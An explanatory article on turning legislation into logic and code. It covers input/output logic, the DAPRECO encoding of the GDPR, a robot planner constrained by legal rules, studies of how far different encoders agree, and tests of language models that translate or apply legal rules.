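A command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false, which Wiles names as one source of the paradoxes. *Input/output logic* therefore represents a norm as a pair (a, b) rather than as a statement. When the facts include a, the system outputs b.

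In *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues sort the pairs into constitutive norms, obligations and permissions. The program applies the constitutive pairs first, then feeds their results and the original facts into the other two sets. To find breaches, it looks for an obligation in the output that contradicts a fact in the input.

The logic still needs rules for combining pairs, and poorly chosen rules bring back Chisholm's line 5. For example, simply chaining "you ought to exercise hard every day" with "if you exercise hard every day, you ought to eat heartily" gives a duty to eat heartily, even for people who don't exercise. A later version of the logic keeps the two outputs together, so the derived duty is to exercise *and* eat heartily.

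Contrary-to-duty obligations need one more step. In a standard example, a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog, the program first records the breach. It then sets aside any norm whose output conflicts with the facts and finds that the remaining norms require the fence and the sign. Wiles's version of the logic leaves this step out.

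The DAPRECO knowledge base applies input/output logic to the GDPR. According to Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini (2020), in *The DAPRECO knowledge base*, it has 966 formulas: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. Robaldo wrote them in about four months. Article 33(2), which covers companies that process data on a controller's behalf, looks like this in plain words:

```
if     controller y has nominated x as its processor,
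       x processes personal data z about person w, and
       x is aware at time t1 of a data breach b affecting z
then   it is obligatory that, at some time t2 not before t1,
       x communicates all information about b to y,
       and this communication is "not delayed"
```

Neither the formula nor the article gives a number for "not delayed", so somebody else has to judge what counts as a delay. The duty also depends on what counts as a data breach, which constitutive rules define. Robaldo and colleagues imagine one court ruling that every unauthorised access is a data breach, and another making an exception for security tests. The knowledge base can store both rulings, marked as incompatible. A processor that detects an unauthorised access during a security test has to notify the controller only under the first ruling.

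Constitutive rules outnumber the rest partly because some duties depend on other duties. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made data public and is obliged to erase them must also take reasonable steps to inform other controllers. The program can use "is obliged to erase" as a condition only if it stores it as a fact. DAPRECO does this by giving each obligation and permission a constitutive rule that records who is subject to it. If it does so without exception, these rules account for 347 of the 619 constitutive rules.

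The actual formulas are much harder to read than the version above. Wiles prints the formula for one sentence, which says that people without ties must leave a room, and comments that "no lawyer will ever write it". *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) describes existing encodings of the GDPR as still largely manual and dependent on experts. DAPRECO suggests that most of a long regulation will fit into this form. It is weaker evidence that an organisation could run its compliance on the result, and Robaldo and colleagues list work that remains before real-world use. In *Deontic Logic Reified*, Robaldo has since built a deontic logic directly on RDF and SPARQL, which are standards for storing and querying linked data, so that checks can run on data stored this way.

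### The Legislated Planner

A compliance checker outputs duties as text for a person to act on. Waldner and colleagues, including Governatori, instead used duties to control a robot's movements before it made them. Cognizant AI Lab, where several of the researchers work, named the system the Legislated Planner in *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026).

A simulated robot arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 centimetres wide, to the cell opposite its starting point. The centre cell is off limits. A yellow sign obliges the robot to take the cube to one of two checkpoint cells first. If the cube has stayed out of the centre so far, the sign turns green and the robot may use the centre. If not, the sign turns red and the robot must stop. The main rules, lightly tidied, are:

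```
R2    cube          =>O  not in_cell(4)
R4    sign(green)   =>P  in_cell(4)
R10   cube          =>O  not in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4)
priority   R4 over R2, R4 over R10
```

Before each push, the planner generates a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long. A *world model*, a neural network trained to predict what the camera will see next, estimates the result of every push. Small add-on networks called probes read the cube's position and the sign's colour from that prediction. The planner then checks the predicted position against the legal rules and deletes any push that would break them. The robot makes the first push of the best remaining plan and starts again.

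Waldner and colleagues ran 400 trials for each type of agent. The legislated agent kept every part of the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of trials, 5.9 times as often as an agent that ignored the law. But it reached its goal in only 66.2% of trials, compared with 99.8% for the agent that ignored the law. A third agent accepted a violation if it brought the cube at least half a cell closer to the goal. It reached the goal in 95.8% of trials but complied far less often than the legislated agent.

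The permission worked roughly as intended. The legislated agent entered the centre in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have while the ban applied, and in 53.5% once the sign was green. In another experiment, a new rule introduced mid-trial required the cube to return to its start and cancelled any green light. This left the cube illegally in the centre in 152 of 400 trials, and R10's remedy had moved it out by the next step in 114 of them. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push.

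The first of the system's two failures was in perception. An otherwise identical agent that received the cube's true position from the simulator complied 93% of the time, so most of the legislated agent's violations came from errors about the cube's position rather than from the rules. The predicted position was off by 3.1 centimetres on average, but by at least 19 centimetres, more than a cell, in the worst 1% of pushes. The errors also triggered remedies for breaches that hadn't occurred. For example, R10 required the cube to be moved out of the centre 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%, though that margin is too small to cover the largest errors.

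The second failure came from turning "not in the centre cell" into an exact physical limit. The rule could apply to the whole cube or only to its midpoint, and to the entire path or only to where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same trials under each reading of the ban:

| What must stay out of the centre | Legislated agent | Agent ignoring the law |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cube, entire path | 65.5% | 11.3% |
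| Whole cube, at rest | 83.3% | 13.0% |
| Midpoint, entire path | 94.8% | 13.8% |
| Midpoint, at rest | 97.8% | 35.2% |

The legislated agent looks almost perfect on the most lenient reading, but its advantage over the lawless agent shrinks from 5.8 times to 2.8 times. Waldner and colleagues note that a legislator drafting the rule would never see this choice of reading. They propose giving each rule the physical definition its drafters had in mind, so that auditors can check the engineer's version against it.

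All this happened in a simulation with one cube, which the team prevented from rotating. The sign changed colour according to the cube's true position, so perception errors never caused a wrong green light. A real checkpoint with its own camera could show green by mistake.

### Duties under uncertainty

The planner's probes give one position for the cube, with no estimate of uncertainty. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) lets norms depend on what an agent believes and on what it considers possible. In its example, a self-driving car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but must not do so if a cyclist is there. A car that is unsure about the cyclist may move if the norm forbids moving only when the car believes there is one, but must stay where it is if the norm forbids moving whenever the car can't rule one out.

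They also give each norm a weight and have the agent choose the action with the smallest total violation in the worst case. Suppose failing to make way has a weight of 1 and moving into a cyclist's path has a weight of 2. If a car can't tell whether a cyclist is there, its worst-case violation is 2 if it moves and 1 if it stays, so it stays. If the road was clear, staying was the wrong choice, though a reasonable one. The weights also cover contrary-to-duty obligations, since breaching both a duty and its remedy always gives a larger total violation than breaching the duty alone.

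Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best choice given the agent's beliefs is also the best choice given the facts, provided that the norms depend only on those beliefs and the beliefs are true. An engineer can meet the first condition by drafting the norms carefully. The Legislated Planner's results show how hard it is to ensure that the beliefs are true. The planner's safety margin works much like the cautious version of the cyclist rule, but no wording helps when a system is certain of something false. Engesser and Ciabattoni's paper is also purely theoretical.

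The 72-hour deadline in Article 33 of the GDPR depends on belief, because it runs from when the controller becomes aware of the breach. If a council never checks its outgoing email, the 72 hours may never start. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic can't express a duty to hold a particular belief, so anyone encoding the rule would have to add a separate duty to carry out the checks.

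## Choosing one meaning when a law is encoded

The Legislated Planner's engineers could write out four readings of the ban on the centre cell and score each one. For most legal words no such list exists, and an encoder can choose one meaning without noticing that there were others.

### The argument for encoding

The argument for encoding statutes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Statutes state conditions and the consequences that follow from them.
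2. Logic can express those conditions and consequences.
3. So a program that contains a faithful encoding, and receives the facts of a case, applies the law to that case.

The British Nationality Act fits the claim about conditions and consequences well. Sergot and colleagues described much of statute law as basically definitional, and Kowalski (2011), in *How to become a British Citizen*, likens the Act's English to the conditional style of computational logic. Other provisions fit less well, such as section 40(2) of Australia's Copyright Act 1968, which lists five matters to consider when deciding whether the use of a work for research or study is fair. The section doesn't specify how many of them make a use fair, so a court has to weigh them together. A program can check that the decision-maker considered all five, but it can't compute from them whether the use is fair.

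The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart supplied the best-known test of the claim about logic. In 1958 he imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. As a logical rule it looks easy:

```
forbidden(x)  if  vehicle(x) and in_park(x)
```

A car is plainly a vehicle, but Hart also asked about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, and the rule doesn't settle whether these count. He later called this property of language *open texture*. Logic can express the rule but can't supply the meaning of `vehicle`. An encoder can add a definition, such as "a vehicle is anything with a motor", but then has to decide whether it should cover electric wheelchairs and battery-powered toys.

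Hart thought that a word has a core of settled meaning, with doubtful cases around it. A program could decide the core cases and escalate the rest, but it could still get some core cases wrong. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to Hart with the example of local people who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think that the rule was meant to keep out the memorial. The program would forbid it without escalating the case.

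Philip Leith, a legal academic, disputed the conclusion in a 1986 article on the Nationality Act program, arguing that its creators had a muddled view of the legal process and of how useful logic programming was in that field. The word "faithful" is a weakness in the argument above, because an encoding may follow the printed text exactly and still get the law wrong once a court has interpreted that text. Sergot and colleagues had picked an Act with no case law, but any Act acquires some when people start to litigate it. Leith (2010), in *The rise and fall of the legal expert system*, quotes a description of such systems as making expertise "essentially immortal". In law that can be a drawback, because a court may reject the reading that a program has preserved.

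The program's creators had claimed less than this criticism might suggest. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, they hoped formalising the Act's definitions might clarify some of the issues behind the controversy over it. Their program left vague terms such as "good character" for an official to judge. Researchers from the same group later tried the method on the law of supplementary benefit, and warned that the method would generally give only a first approximation to a practical system.

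Later defenders also limit the claim. Merigoux and colleagues accept that much law is open to interpretation, but say that some areas leave little room for it and essentially describe an algorithm. Their own field, taxes and benefits, is the obvious example. Even there, someone has to decide when a person born on 29 February turns 21. Interpretation can also change the result of an electoral law, even though turning votes into seats looks like arithmetic. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites work by Coppola in which competing readings of Italy's electoral law, applied to the 2022 data, produce different lists of elected deputies, one of which matches the official result.

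*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) accepts that every encoding is an interpretation. Ideally, an encoding would be checked against a court's ruling, but courts rule only on disputed provisions, so most of a statute has no ruling to check against. Leith was therefore right about the conclusion as stated above, but a weaker one is defensible, namely that a program applies one reading of the law to facts that somebody has already classified. For that to be useful, people need to know which reading the program applies and whether another competent encoder would have chosen it.

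### Three people encode the same Act

In late 2020, an Australian team that included Governatori tested how closely separate encoders agree. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already encoded legislation together, worked on the Copyright Act for up to seven and a half hours a week over two weeks. They used Turnip, a programming language for Defeasible Deontic Logic, in which the encoder must declare every *atom*, a basic statement that can be true or false, before using it in a rule.

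In the first week, the three worked without any contact on sections 40, 41, 41A and 42, which let people use works for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting and agreed there on a shared file of atoms. They then separately encoded sections 31, 32 and 36, on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

The team measured the similarity of two encodings by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number in each. If one person wrote 40 atoms and another wrote 60, and five were the same, the similarity would be five out of 50, or 10%. Much of the initial difference was only spelling and style, so the team also tidied up the names, put verbs into the present tense, repaired rules that wouldn't run, and measured again. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reprints the averages,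 rounded here:

| | Atoms, as written | Atoms, tidied | Rules, as written | Rules, tidied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no contact | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Week 2, after the meeting | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |

Agreeing on terms seems to have helped a great deal with the terms and much less with the rules. Even in the second week, after tidying, most rules still differed. That doesn't mean that most of them disagreed about the law. "If A or B, then C" can be one rule or two, and the measure counts those as different although they always give the same answer. The study was also tiny, and the participants encoded different sections each week. (*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* gives other figures for the first week, with about 3% agreement on rules even when it matched them by meaning, so the exact percentages deserve little trust.)

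Some differences concerned the law. Under section 40(2), a decision-maker "shall" have regard to the five matters, but one of the three participants encoded them as plain facts, with no obligation to consider them. One participant also encoded "research or study" as a single atom, while another used two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, which favours separate atoms. The participants had instructions to encode the statute alone, so they had no reason to know about the case.

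*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, describes a follow-up with eight students in Dhaka, in two groups of four. The researchers taught them to build atoms from fixed sentence patterns, such as subject, predicate and object. When the researchers monitored the work, 87% of the two groups' rules matched exactly. When the groups worked alone on other sections, 18% matched exactly, or 38% after the researchers matched rules by meaning. The sections may have differed in difficulty, but the drop suggests that much of the agreement depended on the monitoring. High agreement between groups with the same teacher also doesn't show that the teacher's reading of the law is correct.

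### Recording the choice

The Australian team proposed a procedure for choosing an interpretation deliberately, based on how Australian courts read statutes. The encoder reads the provision, rereads it in light of the whole Act, its definitions and relevant cases, and then considers Parliament's purpose. If doubt remains, the encoder turns to the courts' general presumptions about statutory language. The encoder then returns to the text, writes the rule and tests it against decided cases. For a simple definition, the early steps may be enough.

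Some terms need a human decision every time. The participants marked these with an asterisk in the atom's description and explained what somebody had to decide, though the team wanted a more robust method. The team also recommended cautious names, such as `potentialCopyrightInfringement`, because a program can't determine that infringement has occurred. It kept the files in a shared repository, where later readers can follow changes.

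In Harrowmere's rule on refused offers, the term that needs this treatment is "medical advice". An entry in the same style might be:

```
medical   "* Applicant refused the offer on medical advice.
          A person must decide whether the adviser counts.
          Reading in use: any registered health professional.
          Reading rejected: doctors only."
```

The last two lines go beyond the Australian method, but they are the part a caseworker would use. Costa's email from her physiotherapist now counts whoever opens her file, and an appeal panel that prefers the narrower reading can see what it is overturning. (Whether the council may settle the point this way is a question of legal authority.)

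### Computing where two encodings differ

People can record a choice only if they notice it. Vernie and Grabmair developed a method for finding unnoticed choices by working out which cases they affect. They gave nine language models the text of ten EU provisions and asked each model to encode all ten. The provisions included four articles of the GDPR, the list of banned practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, and the test for unfair terms in consumer contracts. Each provision has a yes-or-no result, such as "this AI practice is prohibited". The nine encodings of each provision form 36 pairs, for a total of 360.

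Each encoding is a tree, with the legal result at the top and the conditions branching out below it. Every branching point combines the conditions beneath it with "and", "or" or the negation of either. Two models seldom word a condition the same way, and one may split it into three parts where the other has two. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, therefore matched the conditions that mean the same thing. It was chosen because it gave the most consistent results in repeated trials. The most detailed conditions that two trees share then become the yes-or-no inputs for comparing them, and anything more detailed is left out.

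Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act shows how the comparison works. It bans systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, among other traits. It then exempts "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The exemption might cover all law enforcement use, or only law enforcement use of lawfully acquired data. With the labelling of datasets left out for simplicity, the two readings are:

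```
c  =  the system categorises individuals by biometric data to infer race
e  =  the use is in law enforcement
a  =  the data were lawfully acquired

Reading A   prohibited  =  c and not e
Reading B   prohibited  =  c and not (e and a)
```

If c is false, neither reading prohibits the system. If c is true, there are four combinations:

| Law enforcement? | Lawfully acquired? | Reading A | Reading B |
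|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | prohibited | prohibited |
| no | yes | prohibited | prohibited |
| yes | no | **not prohibited** | **prohibited** |
| yes | yes | not prohibited | not prohibited |

The readings differ only for police use of data that nobody acquired lawfully. A person can find that row by eye when there are three inputs, but a table for 30 inputs would have over a billion rows. Vernie and Grabmair therefore used a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula. They had it look for a case in which exactly one of the two encodings gives "yes". Here it would return c true, e true and a false.

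The program next tries to remove each fact from that pattern. If a could take either value, the readings would sometimes agree, so a must stay, and so must c and e for the same reason. The program records the three facts as a minimal pattern of disagreement, excludes that pattern, and searches again. When it finds no more, the recorded patterns cover every case on which the two encodings differ. The method then groups patterns that have the same cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 turns one pattern from each group into a short story for a lawyer to judge. The ten provisions produced 148 stories.

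### Half the comparable pairs differed

Vernie and Grabmair first excluded pairs with too little in common to compare, measured by *coverage*, the matched share of the two trees. In their toy example, all five conditions of one encoding and five of the seven in the other are matched, so the coverage is the geometric mean of 5/5 and 5/7, or about 0.85. They excluded pairs with coverage below 0.4. Most of these came out as equivalent only because they had hardly anything left to differ on. Of the 304 remaining pairs, roughly half were not equivalent.

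Similar trees did not always give similar answers. The number of disagreement patterns in a pair ranged from one to 58,283, and its rank correlation with coverage was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even among the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, 58% differed on at least one case. This makes sense because changing one "and" to "or" leaves every condition in place but may reverse thousands of outcomes.

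Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, found the same mismatch using decision tables from a Dutch government website, which tell people whether a project needs a permit or whether an application is complete. Graus had GPT-5.1 write its own versions of 95 of these decision models from the underlying legal text. In one setup, GPT-5.1 also received each official version's list of inputs and possible outputs, which made its versions much closer in structure to the official ones. For the 58 models that Graus could test with combinations of inputs (13,080 in total), the generated versions gave the official answer on average 51% to 53% of the time.

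The model's version of the rules on reporting wind turbine noise had a structural similarity of 0.85 out of 1 to the official version, but gave the same answer in only 30% of tests. For alarm systems, the similarity was 0.37, but every answer matched because the steps the model left out made no difference. As with the Australian participants' agreed atoms, a shared vocabulary did not produce the same rules. The average probably understates how often answers would match in everyday use, since Graus counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones. The official tables are themselves one reading of the law, so a mismatch doesn't always prove the model wrong.

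Vernie and Grabmair have no official answer to compare with, so a lawyer has to examine each disagreement. In one story, an invented company called SecureBio sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The system is not used to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit it, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 do not. The ninth model's encoding contains no equivalent choice.

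People disagree about this clause too. Without taking a side, Vernie and Grabmair report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exemption, while civil society groups argue for a narrower reading. The story is less tidy than the table above because it mentions lawful acquisition only together with labelling and filtering. But it still directs a lawyer to the disputed phrase, which is hard to spot in two large, similar trees.

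Another disagreement came from a plain mistake. The EU directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers against terms they did not individually negotiate. A term always counts as not negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. If a seller claims that a standard term was negotiated, the seller must prove it. Kimi K2.5 encoded these two rules as conditions that must both hold before a term counts as not negotiated. In the story, a gym manager improvises a term that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and the customer has no say in it. Nobody drafted the term in advance, so it is not unfair under Kimi's encoding. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 treated either condition as sufficient, and the term is unfair under their encodings. Vernie and Grabmair agree with these two models, because the rule on proof is a procedural safeguard for the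 consumer and Kimi had turned it into an extra requirement.

### Errors that no comparison finds

GLM-5.1's encoding gave the right answer in the gym case but was also faulty. Like Kimi's, it made advance drafting part of the definition of "not individually negotiated", when the directive gives it only as one case that always qualifies. Comparing encodings can't expose an error they share, because the error leads them to the same answer.

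Harrowmere's council could use the method on its own software. Version 7 took "homeless" to mean "owed the main housing duty". If a second encoder had worked independently from Part 7 of the Housing Act, the solver would have listed one pattern, an applicant who is homeless but not owed the duty, not restricted, and not overcrowded. Ms Reid fits this pattern, so the council would have found the mistake before she lost a place on any list. But if the second encoder had learned the job from the first, both versions could easily have contained the mistake, and the solver would have listed nothing.

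The disagreement rate also has problems. Each model saw only one article, without the definitions elsewhere in the law, official guidance or court decisions. A lawyer would normally check these, and some disagreements might disappear if the models could too. Nobody has measured how often expert human encoders would disagree under the same test. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote one of the nine encodings of each provision, matched the conditions and composed the stories, so a single misreading could affect several steps. Vernie and Grabmair did not separately test whether the stories match the patterns behind them.

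Checking each encoding against the law itself is slower, but it can find errors that every encoder shares. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, one AI agent wrote a scenario, a rule and a set of facts for an article of the GDPR, and four other agents scored the result on realism, form, logic and law. Drafts that averaged at least 70 out of 100 went to human review. Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning examined 120 of these drafts, and a legal expert then reviewed their judgments.

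The agents did well where the law sets out clear triggers. In one scenario, a customer asks a fitness app for a copy of her data in a reusable format, and the company offers only PDFs. The rule they generated correctly returned that she has the right to her data, whether or not the company respects that right.

They did badly when they described the situation at the wrong level. An invented manufacturer, SteelForm, hires a medical provider to examine its machine operators. The provider may process their health data, under an exception for occupational medicine. SteelForm's personnel department then asks for anxiety scores and medication records to help plan staffing. Much simplified, the rule that the agents wrote and the rule that the law requires are:

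```
generated   lawful(programme)      if  occupational_medicine(programme)
required    lawful(user, purpose)  if  occupational_medicine(user, purpose)
```

The generated rule does not depend on who is using the data or why. Once the provider's examinations qualify for the exception, so does everything else in the programme, and the personnel department gets the anxiety scores. The error came from treating the whole programme as a single unit. Each step of the reasoning is valid, and the text of the exception is not especially vague.

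The study doesn't show how common such errors are, because each reviewer saw different samples and the reviewers had picked the 120 from a pool of 400 for seeming clear and unambiguous. SteelForm's rule still passed both the agents' scoring and that selection before a person noticed what was missing.

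## Language models as translators and appliers of rules

Language models wrote SteelForm's rule and every encoding that Vernie and Grabmair compared. These models are trained to continue text, and they produce code about as readily as prose. A model can also decide a case directly from the English text of the law, without an encoding. Writing an encoding is worth the effort only if it gives better answers than this direct method or makes wrong answers easier to find.

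### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose Harrowmere wants to automate paragraph 6.2, its rule on suspending applicants who refuse an offer. There are three ways to use a model:

- *Direct decision:* the model reads the scheme and an applicant's file, and answers "suspended" or "not suspended".
- *Reviewed rules:* the model drafts an encoding once, council staff read and test it, and a fixed program then applies it to everyone.
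- *Model-run code:* the model writes the code, takes the facts from the file and runs the code on them, with no human review in between.

| | Where an error enters | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct decision | The model's reading of the rule, its reading of the file, or its reasoning | Somebody who works through the same case again |
| Reviewed rules | The encoding, or the facts that staff enter | A reviewer before launch; later, an applicant or an auditor |
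| Model-run code | The code, or the facts that the model takes from the file | An auditor who reads the saved code and facts after the decision |

Dunne refused a flat on medical advice although the council had agreed to adapt it, so paragraph 6.2 requires Dunne's suspension. If a language model decides the case directly and overlooks the clause about adaptation, Dunne will keep receiving offers and have no reason to complain. The model may also give a fluent explanation, but Simpson and colleagues warn that such an explanation need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

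With reviewed rules, the same omission would excuse everyone in Dunne's position. That is a bigger mistake, but it is in one file that staff can test before any applicant depends on it. With model-run code, an auditor can tell after the decision whether the code or the facts were wrong, but before the decision the only check that requires no extra work is whether the code runs.

### Nested exceptions and a moving model

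Simpson and colleagues tested language models' direct decisions on 225 scenarios. Of these, 99 concern two real requirements for British citizenship, 58 an insurance policy and 68 an invented law on spacecraft crews. Each model received the text of the rules and a tidy list of facts, and had to answer yes or no. The strongest models made no mistakes on the citizenship scenarios, where the rules offer several ways to qualify but no deeply nested exceptions.

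The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. As rules:

```
flight_ready(x)  if  hours(x) >= 500 and licence(x)
flight_ready(x)  if  age(x) >= 60 and not orbital(x)
flight_ready(x)  if  hours(x) >= 1000
```

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of the 68 scenarios. In one of the other seven, it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, who qualifies under the last line, apparently because it treated the veterans' exemption as depending on age. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten times, and all 70 answers were wrongful rejections, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not have corrected the errors. GPT-5.4 got all 68 scenarios right, so not every strong model had this weakness.

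They then tried to improve the prompt by telling the model to consider each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applicants, including people with 499 hours, and its score dropped to 44 out of 68. This was only one prompt, and another might do better. Still, an instruction that fixes errors in one kind of case can cause errors in others, so a council that edits its prompt has to retest it on every kind of case.

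In April, most of the failures disappeared. Under the same model name, Opus 4.6 scored 67 out of 68. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios, got all of them right, along with 16 new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft law, though a change that small could be due to chance. Neither provider had announced a new version. If Harrowmere had approved one of these models based on a test in March, the results would no longer have been accurate for the system it was using in April.

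Simpson and colleagues inferred the silent change from the scores, but a testing fault might explain part of the shift. They had already found that their software cut off some of GPT-5.3's replies and marked them wrong, which lowered its score from seven out of 11 to three. They also withdrew a result about GPT-5.4 that they couldn't reproduce. Nobody can recheck GPT-5.3, because OpenAI has withdrawn the model name.

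The rule engine that Simpson and colleagues sell got all 225 scenarios right. But its rules were also the benchmark's answer key, so the perfect score shows only that the engine executes the rules it was given, not that those rules are correct. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance scenarios and their answers, and 20 of the spacecraft scenarios were written after the team had seen where models failed.

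LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks that other researchers wrote, gives a fairer comparison. Simpson and colleagues used 949 cases from nine of its tasks. The facts weren't already laid out for the engine, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted them from each case. Together, Sonnet and the engine got 900 cases right, or 94.8%. Alone, Claude Opus 4.7 got 879, Sonnet 4.6 got 871 and GPT-5.4 got 595. Most of GPT-5.4's deficit came from the format of the prompt. On one contract task it answered "yes" to nearly everything, and removing the worked examples from the prompt raised its score from 83 to 143 out of 154.

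The engine helped most with rules that combine several conditions. On the US rule about hearsay evidence, it got 45 of 47 cases right, while the models alone got between 35 and 40. But Simpson and colleagues chose the hearsay task and two others because those tasks suited the engine, and they had seen the test cases while tuning it. On the six randomly drawn tasks, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. The 49 errors also show that a perfect score can be lost once a model has to supply the facts.

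### Translations that run but are wrong

Anyone reviewing translated rules has to spot the bad translations, which Wiles found surprisingly hard. His test included four translations. One was GPT-4's rule that every man must run, which declared anyone to be a man. The code for the other three ran and looked right but encoded the wrong norm. GPT-4 didn't notice these errors, and Wiles found them only while preparing his 2026 paper.

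One norm required people to leave the room if they were blond or not wearing a tie. GPT-4's code ordered everyone to leave. This was correct for three of its four test people but wrong for Alice, who wore a tie and wasn't blond. Only her result showed the error, and it was clearly visible on the first line.

Under another norm, when a manager has to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda. The code never checked whether anyone was a manager, so in one test it gave this duty to Dave's secretary, although GPT-4 had noted beside the test that Dave was not a manager and his secretary should have no duty.

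The last norm required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. GPT-4 used a function that measures distance along the Earth's surface and ignores altitude, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away.

This was one session with a model from January 2024, so it can't show how often current models make such mistakes. It is better evidence about reviewers. Wiles wanted the code to be right, ran it and read the output, and still missed three errors out of four. (His own tests for Fluffy, the robot guard dog, were faulty too, but they marked correct results as failures, which at least made somebody look.)

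Harrowmere's reviewers can protect themselves by working out the right answers from the scheme before they see the code, and by choosing test applicants on both sides of every exception. The seven applicants in the earlier table would be enough to test paragraph 6.2. Code that suspended everybody would give the wrong answer for Ahmed, Costa and Green.

*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) has a model translate provisions into Python with separate classes for rules, exemptions and references, so that a compliance officer can inspect and test each part. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* describes work with an older model, GPT-4o, on US public benefits rules. Translation went better when the prompts were detailed and the policy logic was simple, though simple logic is also where human encoders need the least help.

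### Code-as-Auditor

A Korean public agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details of this outsourcing until October 2021. Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires such information to be available at any time. A language model that read the case directly concluded that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the details, overlooking the 16 months before the disclosure.

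Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, use this case to introduce a form of model-run code. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. GPT-5 encodes each provision of a law as a condition for when it applies, a condition for compliance, and any effect on other provisions, such as lifting a requirement for consent. A model acting as verifier scores the draft from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including logical completeness and valid syntax. GPT-5 then revises it, for up to ten rounds, and the pipeline keeps the best version.
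2. The code comes with a checklist of questions. For each case, a model splits every question into who, what, when and where, following the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen's account of the limits within which a norm is valid. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers each part with yes, no or "not stated".
3. The program runs the code on those answers and reports a violation wherever a provision applies and its compliance condition fails.

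For the Korean agency, the "when" question was whether it had disclosed the details in June 2020. The answer was no, so the program reported a violation.

Kim and colleagues tested the pipeline on existing case sets for the EU AI Act and the GDPR, and on 406 decisions by Korea's privacy regulator. They compared it with Qwen2.5-7B answering directly and with four other ways of encoding the law, such as first-order logic or triplets of agent, duty and action. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of real violations a method finds with the share of its reported violations that are real.

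| | EU AI Act | GDPR | Korean privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct decision | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| Best of the four other encodings | 87.6 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

The pipeline gained the most on the Korean law, which has the most cross-references for its length. It found 80% of the violations there, but this recall and an F1 score of 55.3 together imply that only about 42% of the violations it reported were real. An investigator could use the output as leads to check, but not as findings.

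The direct baseline is also weak, since Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, whereas GPT-5 wrote the pipeline's code. Kim and colleagues compared the pipeline with stronger models on two further tasks. The pipeline scored 92.0% on a US telemarketing rule, against 90.7% for GPT-5, and 82.7% on US federal tax, against 81.3% for GPT-5 Mini. These leads are about as large as the variation in scores between runs.

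Without the verification loop, the code had syntax errors and the pipeline scored zero. But more checking did not always help, and the Korean score was 16.3 points lower after 14 rounds than after ten. The loop certifies that a procedure is well formed, as SteelForm's rule was, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not certify that the code keeps the meaning of the law.

The pipeline resolves "not stated" answers in favour of the organisation under investigation, and it can't tell whether a fact is missing from the record or the small model overlooked it. But it does list the unanswered questions, which an investigator could check.

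*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested having models translate both the facts and the relevant tax rules into a logic program. OpenAI's o3 did best with this approach, while smaller models solved no more than a handful of cases that way. The paper's strong results with hand-written encodings of the statute suggest that translating only the facts is easier for a model. The paper proposes using o3 to help encode statutes in advance, which would let people review the rules before they are applied.

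### Newer models on benefits and tax

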